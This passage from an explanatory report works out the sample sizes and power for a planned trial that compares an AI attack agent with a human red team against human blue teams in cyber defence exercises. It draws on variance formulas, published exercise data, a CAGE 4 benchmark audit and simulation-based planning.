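After the trial, each team has a measured difference: the share of its matches that the agent won minus the share that the red team won. It strays from the average of 30 points for two reasons. The team's true difference may not be 30 points, which contributes a variance of τ². Luck contributes the rest. A single result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the agent and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the red team, or 0.45 together, and playing m matches against each attacker divides this by m. Averaging over K teams divides everything by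 K:

variance of the average difference = (τ² + 0.45/m) ÷ K

For 80% power, the true difference Δ must be 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.80 standard errors. The square of 2.80 is about 7.85, so:

K = 7.85 × (τ² + 0.45/m) ÷ Δ²

With four matches against each attacker, the bracket is 0.04 + 0.1125 = 0.1525. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.3² gives 13.3, so the trial needs 14 teams. Each team plays eight matches, for a total of 112.

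| Matches per team against each attacker | Teams | Total matches | Teams after small-sample correction | Total matches after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 86 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 | 26 | 104 |
| 4 | 14 | 112 | 16 | 128 |
| 10 | 8 | 160 | 10 | 200 |

The correction is necessary because the formula treats the variation between teams as known. Analysts have to estimate it from the results, and a handful of teams gives a poor estimate. To allow for this, analysts use the t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With eight teams, a difference has to exceed 2.36 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant, and power drops from 80% to about 70%. Adding two teams restores power to 80% in every row of the table.

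As with the design effect, extra matches per team reduce only the variance that comes from luck. Even with unlimited matches, the trial would need six teams after the correction.

Plans with many teams are also safer if the guess for τ is wrong. If τ turns out to be 30 points, the uncorrected requirement rises from 43 teams to 48 when each team plays each attacker once, but from 8 to 12 when each team plays each attacker ten times. A company that doesn't know how much teams differ should recruit as many as it can and have each play fewer matches.

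The formula slightly overstates the variation due to chance. If the agent breaches one team 80% of the time and another 40%, its average rate is 60%, which gives a p(1 − p) of 0.24, but the average of the two teams' p(1 − p) values is 0.20. The plan therefore errs towards too many teams, which is better than too few.

Finding the teams is the hard part. Locked Shields 2023 had 24 teams from 38 countries and ran for two days, from 8:00 to 16:00 each day, according to the Swedish internet company Netnod (2023). An event of that size would have room for one eight-hour match per team against each attacker, which gives a power of only about 52%. The March 2026 rehearsal for Locked Shields was the largest to date and had 16 blue teams, according to a participants' account published by the software company Dynatrace. That would be enough for the third row of the table, but only if every team played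 eight matches. At eight hours each, the matches would take eight working days per team and 1,024 hours of blue-team time in total.

Almost no organiser could run a trial large enough to detect a 15-point difference reliably. With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives 171 teams and 342 matches if each team faces each attacker once, or 54 teams and 432 matches if each team faces each attacker four times. If the company can recruit only nine teams, the number that played in the western regional student final, its power to detect a 15-point difference will never exceed about 50%, however many matches they play.

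Hemming and colleagues recommend checking for such a ceiling first, and their example shows how much depends on the assumed variation. They planned a trial of support for breastfeeding mothers with 20 midwifery teams per arm, hoping to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. Similar trials had produced intraclass correlations between 0.005 and 0.07. With a correlation of 0.005, 22 mothers per team were enough. With 0.07, the trial could not have detected that rise however many mothers each team recruited, and the smallest detectable rise was about 12 percentage points.

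### Three networks or networks in general

An agent's advantage over people may vary by scenario, which the plan so far doesn't account for. For example, an agent may be far better than people at searching a large office network for reused passwords, but no better at getting through a small, carefully monitored one.

If the true difference between the attackers varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the organisers build three scenarios, the average difference has a standard error of 20 ÷ √3 = 11.5 points even with unlimited teams and matches. The smallest average difference the trial could reliably detect is then 2.80 × 11.5, or about 32 points, slightly more than the 30 points the trial is meant to detect.

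Three scenarios give a very poor estimate of how much scenarios vary, so the small-sample correction raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 4.30. The smallest detectable difference then rises to about 65 points.

Psychologists have the same problem when participants all respond to the same few pictures or words. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that in such studies, adding participants typically raises power only up to a maximum below 100%. That maximum depends on the sample of pictures or words, and it may be low.

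The limit applies only if the company claims that the agent breaches company networks in general more often than the red team does, because three networks are a very small sample of those. If the claim covers only these three networks, there is no sampling error between scenarios, and the plan with 16 teams and 128 matches is adequate.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) give the variance of an AI agent's average success rate as the variation between tasks plus the noise left after averaging each task's reruns, all divided by the number of tasks. More reruns per task reduce this noise but not the variation between tasks.

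Their example has 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts at each, and an average success rate of 48%. The standard error is about 2.0 percentage points for a claim about those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for a claim about the wider population of tasks they came from. An analyst who treated each of the 400 attempts as a new task would get 2.5 points, which would make the wider claim look almost three times as precise as it is.

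Reruns work well for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those figures are for a large task set and don't show how the agents would do on different tasks.

A company that will use the agent only on its own network can test it on copies of that network and ignore the variation between scenarios. A developer deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release has to account for that variation, because attackers will choose which networks to use it on.

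For the wider claim, the variance of the average difference has three parts:

variance = τ²/K + σ²/S + 0.45/(K × m)

σ is the standard deviation of the true difference across scenarios, and S is the number of scenarios. The formula assumes that each attacker plays equally often on every scenario, so that a hard network handicaps both attackers. It ignores the possibility that particular teams do unusually well on particular networks.

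With 16 teams, three scenarios and four matches per team against each attacker, the variance is 0.0025 from teams, 0.0133 from scenarios and 0.0070 from luck. Scenarios therefore contribute more than teams and luck combined. The standard error is 15 percentage points, and power is only about 50% even before the small-sample correction. Building eight scenarios instead of three, so that no team defends the same network twice, raises power to about 70%.

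One plan that should work has 24 teams and 12 scenarios. Each team plays four matches against each attacker, with all eight matches on different networks, for a total of 192 matches. The standard error is just under 10 points, and a rough calculation puts the power at about 80% after the correction. At eight hours a match, the plan would take 1,536 hours of blue-team time. The simplest formula, which assumed independent matches and ignored both teams and scenarios, gave a sample size of 84 matches.

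Even this plan assumes that the 12 scenarios resemble a random sample of the networks the claim is about. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the same engineers built all 12 networks from one template, the trial might have only the variety of two or three scenarios.

### Estimates from real exercises

A standard deviation of 20 points between teams is a guess, and published exercises offer only a rough check on it. The best comparison comes from an exercise in Brno in May 2017. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2017) used it to test a feedback tool. Five teams of four professionals, each representing a response team from a Central European country, defended simulated railway systems for six hours. The red team followed a fixed script, so every blue team faced the same attacks.

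The five teams lost 5,000, 8,500, 10,750, 11,000 and 12,000 points to attacks. The average loss was 9,450 points and the standard deviation was about 2,800, or 30% of the average. If breach rates varied in the same proportion, an average rate of 50% would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between teams. The formula for τ then gives 15 percentage points if a team's results against the two attackers have a correlation of 0.5, and 21 if they are uncorrelated.

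This makes 20 points plausible but far from certain. The red team awarded the penalties by judgment, and each team took part only once, so the spread reflects luck as well as skill. The estimate is also very imprecise because it comes from only five teams. If team results follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 15 points is compatible with a true value from about 9 to 43.

A later exercise, Cyber Czech in March 2019, could provide a better estimate because its organisers published the raw records. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) provides about nine million log entries and the schedule of attacks. Five teams started with identical networks and faced a predefined series of attacks. An analyst could match the schedule to the logs to try to work out which attacks succeeded against each team. Several results per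 team would let the analyst separate lasting differences in skill from luck, although one successful attack often makes the next easier.

Some differences between teams seem to last. In *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018) studied eight student teams at the Mid-Atlantic regional of the American collegiate competition, where the red team worked from a playbook of predefined goals. Teams with more experience, better collaboration and more specialised roles tended to do better. Eight teams is a small sample for an analysis with three explanations, but organisers could easily ask about experience beforehand and make sure the most experienced teams don't all face the agent first.

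There is even less data on how much results vary between scenarios. SimSpace's range of 10 to 25 points for one organisation's performance between events reflects changes in tools and familiarity as well as scenarios. None of these figures measures how the gap between two attackers changes from one network to another.

Secrecy is one reason for the shortage. In the thesis *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises*, Maennel (2017) notes that cyber defence exercises are often military and confidential. Maennel proposes recording five timestamps for each incident, possibly from stored network traffic, so that organisers can compare teams without interrupting them. Even a list of matches would help in planning a trial if it gave the attacker, an anonymous team number, the scenario and the result.

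### How the opponent changes scores in CAGE 4

CAGE Challenge 4, a simulated benchmark, provides clearer evidence that results depend on the pairing of attacker and defender. In it, software agents defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. The defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach services, and when the attacker completes damaging actions.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran the benchmark's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, for 100 episodes each against the standard attacker. They then replaced that attacker with their own, Wrecker, which can take the same actions but tends to seize full control of machines sooner and to return to those it already controls.

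| Defender | Score against standard attacker | Score against Wrecker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −928 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | −706 |

Changing the attacker moved the scores by more than 700 points, whereas the two defenders were only 51 points apart against the standard attacker. Most of the damage came from Wrecker returning to machines it had already taken. When it chose machines at random instead but kept its faster route to control, KEEP scored −317. Against eight other scripted attackers from another research group, KEEP scored between −99 and −206.

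The hypothetical trial has the same weakness. A human red team with different habits might do much better or worse against the same defenders, so the trial's result applies only to the company's own red team.

The two changes in the table also illustrate what τ measures. Replacing the standard attacker with Wrecker lowered KEEP's score by 222 points more than H-MARL's, so the gap between the attackers depended on the defender. In proportion, though, the changes were almost equal, with both defenders losing about six times as many points as before. Breach rates can behave the same way. If an agent doubles the red team's breach rate against every blue team, the rate rises by 10 percentage points for a team breached 10% of the time and by 30 for one breached 30% of the time. Planners should therefore decide in advance whether they care about the difference in percentage points or the ratio,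 since τ can be large in points even when the ratio is very consistent.

Chance also had a large effect. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's episode scores against the standard attacker to the defender's own random choices, and the rest to the simulated network it was given. Two runs of the same defender, each averaged over the same 100 networks, differed by as much as 14.9 points. When most of the variation comes from chance, rerunning old scenarios improves an estimate nearly as much as adding new ones. But these networks all came from one generator, and networks built by different companies would probably differ more.

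The audit also found a scoring rule that the benchmark's reward tables don't list. Defenders lose a point each time they order a machine restored from a clean copy, and this penalty accounts for 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. Organisers of a live trial could catch unlisted rules like this by scoring a rehearsal by hand and checking where the points come from.

None of these numbers can be applied to human defenders, because they come from scripted attackers and two trained programs and use a scale that can't be converted to breach rates.

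### Simulating the trial

Power formulas are less reliable when teams drop out, some networks host more matches than others, or there are few scenarios. Planners can instead write a short program that simulates the trial thousands of times and count how often it detects the assumed difference.

1. Set the average breach rates, here 60% and 30%, and choose how much teams and scenarios vary. The simulation needs two kinds of variation for each: in how hard a team or network is to breach at all, and in how much better the agent does than the red team.
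2. Draw the teams and scenarios at random. For the larger plan, that means 24 teams and 12 networks, each with its own difficulty and its own advantage for the agent.
3. Simulate every match on the planned schedule. If the agent has a 70% chance against a certain team on a certain network, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and record a breach if it is below 0.7. Delete some matches at random if technical faults are likely.
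4. Analyse the invented results exactly as planned for the real ones, and record whether the difference is significant and in which direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, with new teams and scenarios each time. The share of trials with a significant result in the agent's favour is the power.
6. Repeat everything with no average difference between the attackers. About 5% of the trials should now be significant.
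7. Change the assumptions one at a time and see which ones matter.

With 5,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about one percentage point if the assumptions are correct, but the assumptions themselves are far less certain than that.

In the second step, adding a random 20 points to a rate of 90%, or subtracting 40 from a rate of 30%, produces an impossible breach rate. Programmers usually avoid this by adding the random amounts to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) for a breach rate p, and converting the result back to a rate. Near a rate of 50%, a standard deviation of 20 points corresponds to about 0.8 in log-odds. The conversion shifts the average rates slightly, so they need checking against the intended 60% and 30%.

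Step six is easy to skip but often the most useful. If 12% of the simulated trials with equally good attackers give significant results, the planned analysis fails to account for something, most likely that the same teams or networks appear many times. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the variation between teams and between scenarios along with the difference between attackers. These models work poorly with very few groups, which the simulation will also show.

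*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power* (2024) uses simulations to estimate power for experiments on how people produce speech. It takes the effect size, the variation between participants and between test items, and the remaining variation from models fitted to earlier data. The simulations cover 12 to 96 participants in steps of 12, with 20, 40 or 90 items, so a planner can see whether adding participants or items would raise power more. A company planning a live trial could run the same kind of simulations for teams and scenarios, but it would have to invent most of the inputs.

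Simulation can also show which questions to leave out. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated 5,000 software teams adopting AI tools. About 50 teams were enough to detect the modelled effect on software stability, but it took about 400 to detect whether that effect depended on a team's capability. The exact numbers are specific to that model, but it is common to need a larger sample to detect a difference in an effect than to detect the effect itself. A trial that can barely show that the agent beats the red team is unlikely to show that its lead is larger against weak defenders.

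### What 20, 50, 100 and 400 matches could support

The table applies the paired plan to four budgets and includes the small-sample correction. It assumes that τ is 20 points and that the organisers can find at most 25 blue teams, about as many as took part in Locked Shields in 2023. The differences apply only to the networks in the trial.

| Total matches | Teams | Matches per team against each attacker | Smallest difference with 80% power | Power to detect 30% against 60% |
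|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | About 70 points | 23% at best |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 41 points | 54% |
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 30 points | 80% |
| 400 | 25 | 8 | 18 points | Over 99% |

Twenty matches can distinguish an attacker that nearly always gets in from one that rarely does. If the success rates are closer than that, the matches are best treated as a pilot. An exact test would have even less power than the 23% in the table, because ten pairs of yes-or-no results can rarely reach significance.

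A trial of fifty matches could detect the difference between a rate of 30% for the red team and about 70% for the agent. The hypothetical company expects the agent's rate to be only 60%, so it would have little more than an even chance of detecting the difference.

A hundred matches are just enough for the planned comparison on a fixed set of networks. They would also give the first decent estimate of τ for human teams, which might be more useful to later planners than the result of the comparison.

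With 400 matches, the company could detect a rise from 30% to about 50%. It could also run a non-inferiority trial with a margin of about 16 points, to show that a cheaper agent is not much worse than its red team. If it could find 200 teams and have each play only two matches, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 18 points to 14.

A trial needs a larger difference to support a claim about networks in general than one about only the scenarios tested, whatever the number of matches. With 16 scenarios and the assumed variation of 20 points between them, the smallest detectable difference rises from 30 points to roughly 35 with 100 matches, and from 18 points to roughly 24 with 400. With only three scenarios, even a trial of 400 matches could not reliably detect a difference of 30 points.

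*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to justify their sample size, state the smallest effect they could detect and explain which results depend on one another. The organisers of a live trial can write all of this down before the first match, including the values they assumed for τ and σ. Readers can then replace an assumption they don't believe and recalculate which effects the trial could have detected.

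The assumptions behind the largest budget are also less likely to hold. Each of the 25 teams would play 16 eight-hour matches, which would take more than three working weeks. By the last week, the defenders would know both attackers far better than a company would know a real intruder.
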